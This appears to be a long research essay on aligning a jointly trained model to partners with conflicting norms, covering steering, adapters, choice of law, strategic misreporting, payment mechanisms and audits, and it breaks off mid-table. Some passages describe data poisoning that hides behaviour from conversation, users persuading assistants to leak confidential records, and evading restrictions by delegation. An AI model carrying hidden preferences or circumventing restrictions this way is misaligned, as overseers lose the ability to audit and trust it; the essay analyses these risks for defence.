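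Local tuning may also weaken norms that all partners share. In one run, the chat model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 1.00 to 0.88 after training on the Arabic articles. The model not yet tuned for chat showed no drop, and jneums thinks the tuning eroded the chat model's earlier safety training, rather than that the articles' content caused the loss. Partners who rely on red lines in the shared base model would need to retest each model derived from it.

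The same code includes an experiment that more directly addresses whose norms survive. In each round, several copies of a model each train on a different culture's texts, and the coordinator averages their weights. The program then measures how far apart the cultures still are, which would show whether merging preserves their differences or draws them all towards an average. When jneums submitted the code in June 2026, the experiment had run only on a toy model with placeholder texts, to check that the program worked.

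## One model that follows different rules for different partners

Pooling, weighing and merging are all meant to produce one behaviour that every partner can accept, so they fail when one partner's law requires something that another's forbids. A model can instead take the partner's identity as part of the request and follow that partner's rules. Bank B's assistant would then report a suspicious transfer and Bank A's would keep it confidential, with both running on the same weights.

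Let $a$ stand for the partner whose rules apply, and $M(x,a)$ for the model's response to request $x$ under those rules. A compromise needs one response that lies in every permitted set at once. A model that switches between rules needs only

$$M(x,a) \in S_a(x) \quad \text{for each partner } a,$$

which is possible as long as no partner's rules contradict themselves. The catch is that somebody has to determine $a$ for every request, and the model has to keep the partners' rules from mixing.

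### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect more than one set of values. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable (the Overton window), presents every reasonable answer to a question, where a reasonable answer has some evidence behind it or substantial public support. A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 70% of Canadians favour a policy, 70% of the model's responses favour it too.

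The Overton form suits matters of opinion, such as advice on a moral dilemma. It would also suit an officer who wants to know how each ally's law treats a weapon. But a model that takes actions can't both report a transfer and not report it. Even in conversation, listing every reasonable answer breaks a partner's law if that law forbids giving one of them.

Matching a population is useful for simulating survey respondents, but with binding rules it amounts to choosing at random whose law to break. Sorensen and colleagues themselves consider the method's randomness undesirable where developers need tight control of a model's behaviour.

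That leaves steering, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also considers the best fit for organisations with different policies. In one of the domains it tested, however, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though some matched an organisation's decision process much better than others. A partner that checks only the decisions could therefore approve a model that doesn't apply its policy, and find out only when an unusual case comes up. Sorensen and colleagues add that somebody must decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and that steering it with a broad label, such as a nationality, invites stereotypes. Partners with written rules are less exposed to stereotyping because they can steer the model with the rules themselves.

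### Ways to keep partners' rules apart

Putting a partner's rules in the model's instructions takes the fewest resources of any method. The partner can read and change this text in minutes, and its confidential caveats never enter the shared weights. However, every partner then depends on the same weights to follow its rules.

An adapter gives each partner some weights of its own. In the common LoRA method, developers freeze the base model's weights $W$ and train a small correction for partner $a$:

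$$W_a = W + B_a A_a.$$

$B_a$ is tall and narrow and $A_a$ is short and wide, so they contain few numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, and a correction of width 16 adds 131,072, or less than 1%. Partners can store their adapters on their own servers, and training one adapter doesn't change the others. But every adapter corrects the same base model, with whatever norms that model already has. Loading two adapters at once adds their corrections together, so the partners are merging weights again.

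*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, lets a data owner withdraw its contribution later and leave the rest of the model working, which ordinary shared weights don't allow. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of several parallel modules. Each owner trains a module alongside a frozen public one, without seeing anyone else's data, and the modules can then be combined without further joint training. Across 31 tasks, adding the owners' modules improved on the public model by an average of 41%.

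The modules in *FlexOlmo* contain knowledge of subjects such as news and computer code, not rules. A prohibition is harder to put in a module because it has to restrain what the other modules produce. If the router bypasses the module that learned the prohibition, or the module's owner withdraws it, the model may stop following the prohibition.

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) give each community its own small model, which generates a comment for a large model to use in its answer. They tuned six copies of Mistral-7B on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. To present a range of views, the large model summarises all six comments. To answer from a requested perspective, it uses the comment that best reflects that perspective. To match a population, it computes answer probabilities from each comment separately and averages them, weighted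 by community size.

In one steering test, the system had to judge whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. The chat version of Llama 2 13B was right 21% of the time on its own, 28% when the prompt asked for diverse values, and 52% with the community models. ChatGPT scored 60%, 66% and 73% in the same three conditions. A second test asked for the most common answer that a particular American group gave to a survey question. The community models raised Llama 2's score to 51%, from 46% with prompting, and ChatGPT's to 56%, from 53% on its own. Both scores are far below the accuracy needed to follow a statute.

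A bigger concern for partners is how the large models summarised the comments. On average, only 51% of the comments were reflected in the final response, and 34% of its sentences had no basis in any comment. Such a summary could easily omit a partner's legal prohibition. The design does make gaps easy to fill, though. Adding one model trained on African cultural texts brought the system's answers 6.7% closer to survey results from Nigeria and Kenya, without reducing its fit to unrelated communities.

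*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give a range of views, without the extra models. This design has fewer parts, but a partner has no separate part to inspect or withdraw.

Developers can also preserve disagreement in the reward. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of reward functions $r_j$, each with a weight $\alpha_j$, and propose training a separate policy on each. They call the set calibrated if, for any two responses,

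$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = p^*(x,y_1,y_2),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. Suppose 70% of annotators favour a refusal and 30% an answer. One reward function has to take a side, which leaves a squared error of at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 leave none. On four datasets, sets of only two to four reward models achieved a lower error than any single function that takes sides could have done. The gains tapered off at around six.

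The method learns from anonymous votes, so its reward functions need not match any partner's rules. If two partners disagree about two kinds of request, one may be strict about both and the other lenient about both, or each may be strict about a different one. The votes split evenly in both cases, so the method could produce two functions that each match a partner's rules on only one kind of request.

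Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can discard functions that disagree unusually often with the population, without losing much calibration. This is sensible for eccentric annotators, but it could exclude a partner whose law differs. If six partners agree on every disputed request and the seventh disagrees because of its law, the seventh's function disagrees with the group six times as often as each of the others does, and a developer might discard it as an outlier. Separate reward models for each partner avoid both problems.

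| Method | What one partner controls alone | What partners still share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in context | A text | All the weights |
| Adapter | A small correction to the weights | The base model |
| Removable module | A module trained on its own data | The router and the public module |
| Community model | A separate small model | The large model that reads its comments |
| Calibrated reward set | Nothing | The anonymous votes and the starting model |

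### A request that involves three partners

All these methods assume that somebody knows whose rules apply. In a joint operation, that may be the very point in dispute.

Suppose an operator from partner A asks a model on partner B's computers to search partner C's drone footage. She wants to know who drove through a crossroads last week, and she wants the model to keep the images. The crossroads is in a fourth country, D.

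| Partner | Identifying drivers by their faces | Keeping the images |
|---|---|---|
| A, whose operator asks | Permitted | Required, as a record of the search |
| B, whose system searches | Forbidden | Permitted |
| C, whose data it searches | Permitted | Forbidden |

The model's context can include the operator's nationality, the location of the computers, the owner of the footage and all three rulebooks, but none of this determines $a$. If the rules depend on the operator's nationality, the model identifies the drivers and keeps the images. If they depend on the computers' location, it identifies nobody. If they depend on who owns the footage, it may identify the drivers but must delete the images. Separate adapters would not help, because B's server could load any of the three, and each would work as its owner intended.

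The strictest-rule approach works for the first column, since all three partners' rules allow the model not to identify anyone, but it fails for the second, where A requires what C forbids. The allies might find a way around the conflict, perhaps by having A accept a log of times and file numbers instead of images. Their lawyers would need to check that option before the operation, because the model can't change A's law.

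### How courts choose between legal systems

When a lawsuit involves several countries, courts use choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs. The traditional rule for injuries applies the law of the place where the harm occurred. The European Union's Rome II regulation of 2007 still starts from this rule for most claims outside contract. The rule is predictable, but here it would select the law of country D, which isn't a partner and whose law the model may never have been trained to follow.

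Under the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, which the American Law Institute published in 1971, a judge applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The judge weighs where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties are based and where their relationship is centred. One judge might choose B's law because the search ran there, and another might choose A's because A's officer ordered it. A model that applied this test to each request would be as hard to predict as the judges are.

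Under interest analysis, an approach associated with the American scholar Brainerd Currie, courts consider the purpose of each law. If B banned face recognition only to protect its own residents, it has little interest in drivers in D, and there may be no real conflict over identification. The conflict over the images is real, because A wants its operators to be accountable and C wants to protect the people its drones film. Currie generally wanted courts to apply their own state's law in such cases, so the result would depend on where somebody sued. Californian courts instead compare how much it would harm each state's policy if the other state's law applied.

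Companies can often avoid these arguments by naming the governing law in their contract, although some mandatory rules apply whatever the contract says. Such clauses are probably the best precedent for joint training. The partners could agree in advance that the owner of the computer decides questions about identification and the owner of the data decides questions about storage. Courts also sometimes apply different countries' laws to different issues in one case.

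But choice-of-law rules are mainly for private disputes. Rome II excludes liability for acts of state authority and claims over privacy violations, and either exclusion would rule out the drone search. A criminal or military court generally applies its own state's law. So even if all three allies agree that C's rule governs the footage, the operator may break A's law when the model deletes the images.

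### When several users give conflicting instructions

Models sometimes fail to keep users' rules apart even when told who has priority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where one assistant served several people. Chat models normally learn from conversations with a single user, and the tested systems had no separate channels for different users, so the researchers put everyone's messages into one channel, with names attached.

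In the first test, users with different levels of authority gave conflicting instructions. For example, a chief executive might say to stop developing a new model while an engineer asks to continue. The best models almost always chose the right instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9, on a measure that penalises both accepting invalid instructions and rejecting valid ones. The models had more trouble carrying out the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when users' instructions were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

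The second test is closer to C's position as the owner of the footage. The assistant guarded confidential records, such as a salary database, while unauthorised users tried to persuade it to give them access. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol's privacy score ended at 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for serving users entitled to the information. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 balanced the two best, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for service.

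The presence of other users also affected privacy scores, in opposite directions for different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.3 with several users and 89.6 when the attacker was the only user. GPT-5.2 scored a perfect 100 with several users and 68.1 with only the attacker. A partner that tests a shared model only with its own staff could therefore misjudge how well the model will protect its data in a coalition.

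Yang and colleagues then gave the highest authority to the users with the most junior job titles, and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models were unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points of accuracy. In a coalition, a model with this weakness might defer to a foreign colonel over the captain whose rules apply. Adding a verified register of users and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. Yang and colleagues argue for checking permissions outside the model instead of relying on the prompt alone.

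The workplaces were fictional, and one known ranking of priorities applied to everyone in them. A, B and C have no such ranking, so their problem is probably harder than these results suggest.

### Layers of authority

Commercial model developers usually rank their own instructions above everyone else's. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, the constitution it revised on 29 October 2026. Five values, including faithfulness to human intent, now organise the guidance, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

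Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Root-level rules, the highest kind, come only from the Model Spec. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines are weaker still because context alone can override them.

Each layer can narrow the set of responses permitted by the layer above but can't widen it. This avoids the empty intersection as long as the top layer permits at least one response, because the model ignores any lower instruction that falls outside the set. But it doesn't help a partner whose legal duty conflicts with a higher layer. If the top layer forbade disclosing customers' affairs, the model would never make the disclosures that Bank B's reporting law requires.

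Conflicts can also arise within the top layer. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis at root level on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of "applicable laws". Bank B's duty to report could bring these two aims into conflict, because reporting exposes a customer's information and not reporting breaks the law. Preventing violations of "applicable laws" also requires somebody to have already decided whose law applies.

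A coalition might want to copy one of the additions, the rule that models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Without it, a model bound by B's ban on face recognition could pass the footage to an ally's system and return the names.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to countries. In Estonia, it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. In its consumer products, the company has promised to mark information it adds or removes for a country. Localisation can't override the binding rules in those products, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) made an exception for legal compliance. That exception gives a government that wants different content a reason to pass a law instead of asking.

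All of this works because one company writes the top layer. Partners who train a model together have no obvious candidate to write it. Even in Project Tapestry, where partners control their own derivatives, they have to agree on the base model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can also reject the developer's top layer. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

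The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

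Anthropic was a supplier, not a partner in training, and another country's courts might well decide differently. Still, the majority's reasoning extends beyond the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. In joint training, every partner can influence the model to some degree, including partners that ask for no restrictions. A state that shared the Pentagon's concern could demand its own copy of the weights and refuse later updates. That would protect it from changes by its allies, but the state could then retrain its copy and remove any limits the allies had put there.

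## Partners who misreport or try to steer the model

A partner can gain influence over a shared model by misreporting what it wants, even if it doesn't control the weights. Most methods of combining partners' data or scores assume the reports are true, and under many of them a partner can get a result it prefers by misreporting strategically.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose two partners are setting the confidence at which a shared model flags a vehicle as hostile. Partner 1 wants 60% and Partner 2 wants 90%. The coordinator trains the model to use the average of the two numbers they report.

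| | Partner 1 reports | Partner 2 reports | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Partner 1 exaggerates | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Partner 2 exaggerates in return | 30 | 100 | 65 |
| Partner 1 exaggerates further | 20 | 100 | 60 |

The contest ends there, because Partner 2 can't report more than 100%. Partner 1 gets exactly the threshold it wanted, while Partner 2 ends up 30 points from its target instead of 15. If Partner 1 had wanted 30%, the reports would have ended at 0% and 100% and the threshold at 50%, compared with 60% under honest reporting. In both cases, mutual exaggeration helps the partner whose real position is closer to the middle of the scale, because that partner has more room to exaggerate.

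Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that this kind of contest has only one possible outcome. For $n$ equal partners on a scale from 0 to 1, *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) gives that outcome as the median of the partners' true positions and the fixed points $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. Here the true positions are 60 and 90 and the fixed points are 0, 50 and 100, so the median is 60. A coordinator could apply this formula openly from the start. No partner would then gain by lying, and the coordinator would get the same threshold and learn what the partners really want.

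*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) concludes that extreme exaggeration is inevitable when a coordinator averages. It also gives reasons averages remain popular: they are easy to explain, and a policymaker may want outliers to keep some influence. With an ordinary median, by contrast, three partners who want thresholds of 50%, 50% and 99% get 50%, and would get 50% whatever the third partner wanted.

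Partners who merge weights can exaggerate through the size of their updates. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, analyse partners who train together to estimate a common average. If one of $N$ partners multiplies its updates by $a$, the final distance between the shared result and that partner's own target shrinks to

$$\frac{N}{a+N-1}$$

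of what it would have been. One partner in four that triples its updates ends up a third closer to its target, with half of the total influence instead of a quarter. The error averaged over all partners rises. Large language models are less predictable than this simple problem, but the incentive is the same.

A rule that protects the worst-off partner by picking the option with the highest minimum score rewards a different kind of lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people both score a compromise at 0.5, while the alternative is worth 0.75 to the first person and 0.375 to the second. If both report honestly, the rule picks the compromise. If the first person falsely scores the compromise at 0, the rule picks the alternative, which that person prefers.

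### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Partners can still benefit from misreporting their preferences when those preferences are combined by voting. Preference training approximates a Borda count, under which red beat blue by 7 points to 6 in the earlier example of five people choosing a colour. If two of the three people who liked blue best had falsely ranked red below green, red would have dropped to 5 points and blue would have won.

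Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance has this weakness. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates the theorem precisely. Suppose that voters rank the options in any order they like, and that a rule always picks a single winner from their ballots without using chance. Then at least one of the following is true:

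- some voter can, in some situation, get a result it prefers by misstating its ranking;
- one voter is a dictator, who always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes;
- the rule can produce no more than two different outcomes.

The theorem shows only that a profitable lie exists for some combination of preferences, not that such combinations are common or that voters would recognise them. Partners in joint training are more likely than ordinary voters to recognise them, because the partners are few, know a good deal about one another's positions, and can simulate the rule before they submit anything.

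Language models choose responses partly by chance, so the 1977 extension is also relevant. Gibbard proved that if a rule may use chance but must be strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by lying, it must be a random mixture of two simple types. In one type, only one voter's ballot counts. In the other, the outcome always comes from the same two options. For example, drawing one ballot from a hat and following it is strategyproof, and so is drawing two options from a hat and taking a majority vote between them. Gibbard considered all such mixtures "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide.

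The theorem need not hold if voters' preferences are restricted. If every partner has an ideal threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues found another exception for preferences that are weighted sums of fixed features, when the model chooses between two responses to each request. The coordinator asks each partner only which response it prefers, and combines the votes by any rule under which extra support never hurts a response and a unanimous choice always wins. Partners then gain nothing by exaggerating, because a vote records which response they prefer but not how strongly. The drawback, as with pooled comparisons, is that the votes don't reflect how much is at stake for each partner.

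A binding norm also makes honest reports hard to distinguish from exaggerated ones. A partner with an absolute prohibition has to represent it as a very large penalty, and the others can't tell whether that number reflects the partner's law or a wish for more influence over the model. They can check a published statute, but they usually can't read classified rules of engagement.

### Charging partners for their influence

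Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, try to make honesty pay. In their model, a company offers to tune one language model for several groups. Each group $i$ reports a reward model and its size $w_i$, and may lie about both. All scores are at least zero, and either the highest is 1 or they add up to 1. The company then chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

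$$\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is the average score that group $i$ gives the model's responses.

A group can gain by overstating its size. Sun and colleagues prove that it can usually also gain by lying about its preferences. If a group scores some responses higher than others and none at zero, it can gain by lying whatever the other groups report. For instance, it can report a lower score for its least favourite response. If it scores some response at zero, it can still gain by lying under a further condition, which Sun and colleagues expect to hold in most cases.

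This example shows how much a group can gain by misreporting. Group 1's true scores are 1 for response A and 0.5 for response B. Group 2 scores A at 0.4 and B at 1. The groups are the same size, the model starts out equally likely to give either response, and $\beta = 0.1$. In the right-hand column, Group 1 falsely scores B at 0.

| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model gives response A | 27% | 98% |
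| Group 1's true average score | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Group 2's true average score | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Payment by Group 1 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Group 1's score minus its payment | **0.53** | 0.41 |

The payments in the table follow the rule that Sun and colleagues propose, which extends a well-known method from auction theory called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG. Each group pays for the loss that its participation imposes on everyone else. Let $W_{-i}(\pi)$ be the company's objective with group $i$'s score left out. Group $i$ pays

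$$p_i = \max_{\pi'} W_{-i}(\pi') - W_{-i}(\pi),$$

the best total the others could have had without group $i$, minus what they get from the model the company actually trains. Group $i$ is then left with

$$w_i V_i(\pi) - p_i = \big[w_i V_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi)\big] - \max_{\pi'} W_{-i}(\pi').$$

Group $i$'s report cannot change the last term. The part in square brackets is the company's objective, calculated with group $i$'s true score and size. If the group tells the truth, the company maximises what the group wants it to maximise, so lying cannot make the group better off.

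With a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best choice differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report. The method needs an objective that is a sum, so it doesn't extend to the minimum rule or the Nash product. It also takes a lot of compute, because calculating $p_i$ exactly means training an extra model without group $i$, for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these extra runs early, or using versions of the model saved during the main run. Early stopping preserves the incentive to be honest but can make some payments negative, while using saved versions weakens the guarantee of honesty.

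The researchers tested the rule with Llama-2 7B. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the other, the groups cared about the faithfulness and the general quality of summaries. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. A group could either overstate its size or report scores that exaggerated its difference from the other group. Either lie gave the group a model it preferred, but once the researchers deducted payments, honest reporting was the group's best option in every case they report.

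Reward models stood in for the groups in these experiments, and they could misreport in only two ways. To save computing, the researchers blended models that had each been trained on one reward and chose among the blends, instead of training a new model for every report. The experiments confirm that misreporting works on real models and that the payment calculations hold, but they don't show how organisations would respond to being charged.

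### Whether hospitals or states could pay

The idea is plausible for hospitals in the same city, which Sun and colleagues mention as possible users. These hospitals share most of their values, already have budgets and contracts, and may differ only over matters such as how much detail a discharge summary needs. They would still have to decide how much money a point of reward is worth. A poor hospital might also give up a preference that matters to its patients because it couldn't afford the charge.

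The partners would also have to decide who receives the money. According to *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), VCG payments are "burned" if there is no outside party, such as a seller, to receive them. If the coordinator keeps them, it profits from disagreement among the partners. Partners can get some of the money back without weakening the incentive to report honestly, but only if each one's refund doesn't depend on its own report. Chen and Wang designed payments that partners make directly to one another and that sum to zero. Under their scheme, the total a partner can gain by manipulating its updates stays finite however long training lasts. They tested it on recognising images and predicting the next character in Shakespeare, which both have correct answers.

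Payments seem unsuitable for states with conflicting laws. The partner with the most unusual law would tend to pay the most, because accommodating that law changes the model most for everyone else, and a partner that agreed with the majority might pay nothing. A state would in effect be paying to obey its own law. Payments also make sense only if enough money can make up for any bad response, and it can't make up for an unlawful strike. Allies could perhaps use payments for choices that all their laws leave open, such as which language the model handles best.

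### Honest feedback without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and ask what RLHF can achieve without them. In their model, each of $k$ labellers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, and can answer comparisons as if the weights were different. They want a policy that maximises the average reward across labellers.

A single liar can ruin the result. In their example, all the labellers but one want response A. The remaining labeller gets nothing from A and a tiny benefit from B, which also has a feature that nobody cares about. That labeller pretends to care about the irrelevant feature as strongly as the method allows. Its false preference narrowly outweighs everyone else's real ones, so the model gives B and almost all the benefit disappears. (This works because the others' preferences are individually mild, and together only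 match the strongest preference that one labeller may report. A tighter limit on each partner's scores would make the attack harder.)

Guaranteeing honesty can also reduce the average reward. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to randomized methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method for $k$ partners can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. For example, suppose a method always follows one partner, the dictator. The dictator's favourite response is worth 1 to it and almost nothing to the others, while another response is worth 1 to each of the others and only slightly less to the dictator. With four partners, choosing the dictator's favourite achieves about a quarter of the best possible average reward. This is a worst case, and partners who mostly agree would lose much less.

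Their own method does better by adding assumptions. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If three labellers give caution weights of −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 even if the third labeller claims a weight of 50. A labeller could move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which would push the result away from what that labeller wants.

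This reasoning treats each feature separately, so the method assumes that the model can adjust each one independently. That assumption would fail if more caution always meant less detail. A labeller may also still gain by lying when estimates come from limited data. The bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

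The guarantee on quality is less useful for a small coalition. Part of the possible loss shrinks only as the number of labellers grows, because the median of many people drawn from one population tends to be close to their average. Three states are not a random sample from one population, so their median can be far from their average. If their weights on caution are 0, 0 and 10, the average is 3.3 but the median is 0, and a norm found only in the third state's law disappears from the result. Using the median protects a coalition from a partner that invents an extreme preference, but it also reduces the influence of a partner whose law really is unusual.

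### Weighting contributors by their record

Developers often collect feedback in repeated rounds, which makes it possible to reward contributors who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each labeller for the probability that one response will prove better than another. The model then goes into use, and customers' experience settles which response was better. If $e_i$ is labeller $i$'s average squared error in a round, the system multiplies that labeller's weight by

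$$1 - \alpha e_i.$$

For five labellers and 100 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.12. A labeller with a steady error of 0.1 would finish with about 40 times the weight of one with an error of 0.4.

When labellers are weighted by their squared error, those who want more weight do best by reporting honestly. A labeller who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Hao and Duan prove that, over time, the combined forecast does about as well as the best single labeller. Neither simple averaging nor the median achieves this. In their model, each labeller wants the system to adopt their answer, so under a median rule they all converge on the same arbitrary number. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because their labellers care about what the model does.

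Hao and Duan tested their system in a simulation of text summarisation, with randomly generated labellers and correct answers. Allies could use something similar for questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle belonged to a militia, if later intelligence settles the matter. Disputes about law have no later result to score partners against. If customers decide which response was better, a partner whose law differs from most customers' wishes will look inaccurate and lose its influence, even if it reports that law faithfully. Partners may also have goals beyond gaining influence. One could build up a good record on routine cases and then use its influence in the one dispute it cares about.

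### Hidden preferences and joint audit

Exaggeration leaves a trace in a partner's reports, but the partner's data or weights can also carry a preference that it never declared, such as a slight lean in how the model describes a rival or a change in behaviour that appears only in a rare situation. The partner may not know about the preference, for example if it used another developer's model to label its examples. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses strategic feedback and poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting training data, as parts of one problem, and recommends changing how developers both collect and combine data. Medians and limits on scores help against contributions that stand out, so they may miss a hidden preference.

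The fictional Charter experiments showed that changing 2% of the worked examples can largely reverse a model's behaviour with little sign of it in conversation, so interviewing the finished model is not enough. In a shared audit, the partners test the model together before anyone deploys it. Each partner can write its own cases and keep them secret until the test, so that nobody else can train the model to pass them. An audit can reveal a preference that affects the cases in the test, but it can't prove that no others exist. If a preference appears in only one request in a million, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including such a request. Auditors are more likely to find a hidden preference if they concentrate on situations where some partner would benefit from a biased answer.

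Provenance records show who supplied each example, when, and in which version. If they include digital fingerprints of the files, they can also show whether anyone altered the data after submission. If an audit finds a problem, the partners can trace the suspect data, remove it and retrain. But even a complete record doesn't show that the data is harmless. In federated training the records contain less information, because each partner submits weights and keeps its examples on its own systems. Inspectors can't yet reliably determine a model's norms from its weights.

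Reproducible training lets a partner repeat the run with the same data, code and settings. If the weights match, the coordinator used only the inputs it declared. Small differences between processors can prevent an exact match even when everyone has been honest. A successful repeat also reproduces any preference hidden in the declared data, so it checks the coordinator but not the other contributors.

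To check a contributor, the partners could retrain the model without that partner's data and compare the two versions. Sun and colleagues need the same extra runs to calculate payments, so a coalition could use them for both purposes. A difference between the versions shows what the contribution changed, but not whether anyone intended the change. The partners would also need several runs to distinguish that difference from random variation. The comparison can still miss a preference that appears only in untested situations, or one that another partner's data also produces on its own.

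For military partners, secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to inspecting training data than cost. The data that most need inspection may be data their owner can't legally show an ally. The allies could appoint inspectors with clearance from every country, or let each country inspect its own data and certify the result. Certification is easier to agree on, but it requires the others to trust the partner they wanted to check.

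## How the base model, training order and test method shape the result

Even if every partner reports honestly and accepts the aggregation rule, their shared model may follow norms that none of them supplied. Some of these norms come from the base model. Others depend on which stage of training a partner contributes to, or on details such as the rating scale that annotators use. Partners also need a reliable way to tell whose norms the finished model follows. Comparing its answers with opinion surveys is a common method, but it is less reliable than it seems.

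### The base model's influence

Vincent Caldeira, chief technology officer at Red Hat, said in FutureCIO's *Tapestry, a potential solution to build culturally-diverse open models for APAC* (2026) that a recent study had found most AI models aligned with North America, whichever country had tuned them. He called the result "very shocking" but did not name the study. The closest match is *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which found that American values persist in Chinese models. Earlier evidence of a Western skew came almost entirely from American-made models. A 2024 study did compare American and Chinese models, but its human sample consisted of only 30 Chinese university students.

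Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a similar pattern among twelve models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. They asked each model ten survey questions and used the answers to place it on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four from China, were all in the self-expressive half.

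"North American" is probably too precise a label, though. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among answers that were each valid in some culture. The models picked Nordic and Germanic answers more often than those of English-speaking countries, and rarely picked answers from Eastern Europe (5.6%) or the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%). McIntyre (2026) reported that Transformer Lab, an AI company in Toronto, had found leading models closer to Canadian opinion than to American. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the combined output of ten models held a middle ground and, of 20 countries, matched the United States best.

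*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) contradicts this pattern. It found that American and Chinese models each reflect the values of their home country. It used statements from real debates instead of a standard questionnaire, which may partly explain why its result differs.

All these studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Comparing a derivative with its base model is more useful to partners. *Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) did this for India, as part of a comparison between five models tuned for Indian users and five global ones. On the cultural map, the United States lay closer to India than any of the Indian models did, so by that measure an average American would have been a better guide to Indian values. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions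 about each country's customs. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after Indian developers tuned the model.

| Starting model | Indian derivative | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|---|
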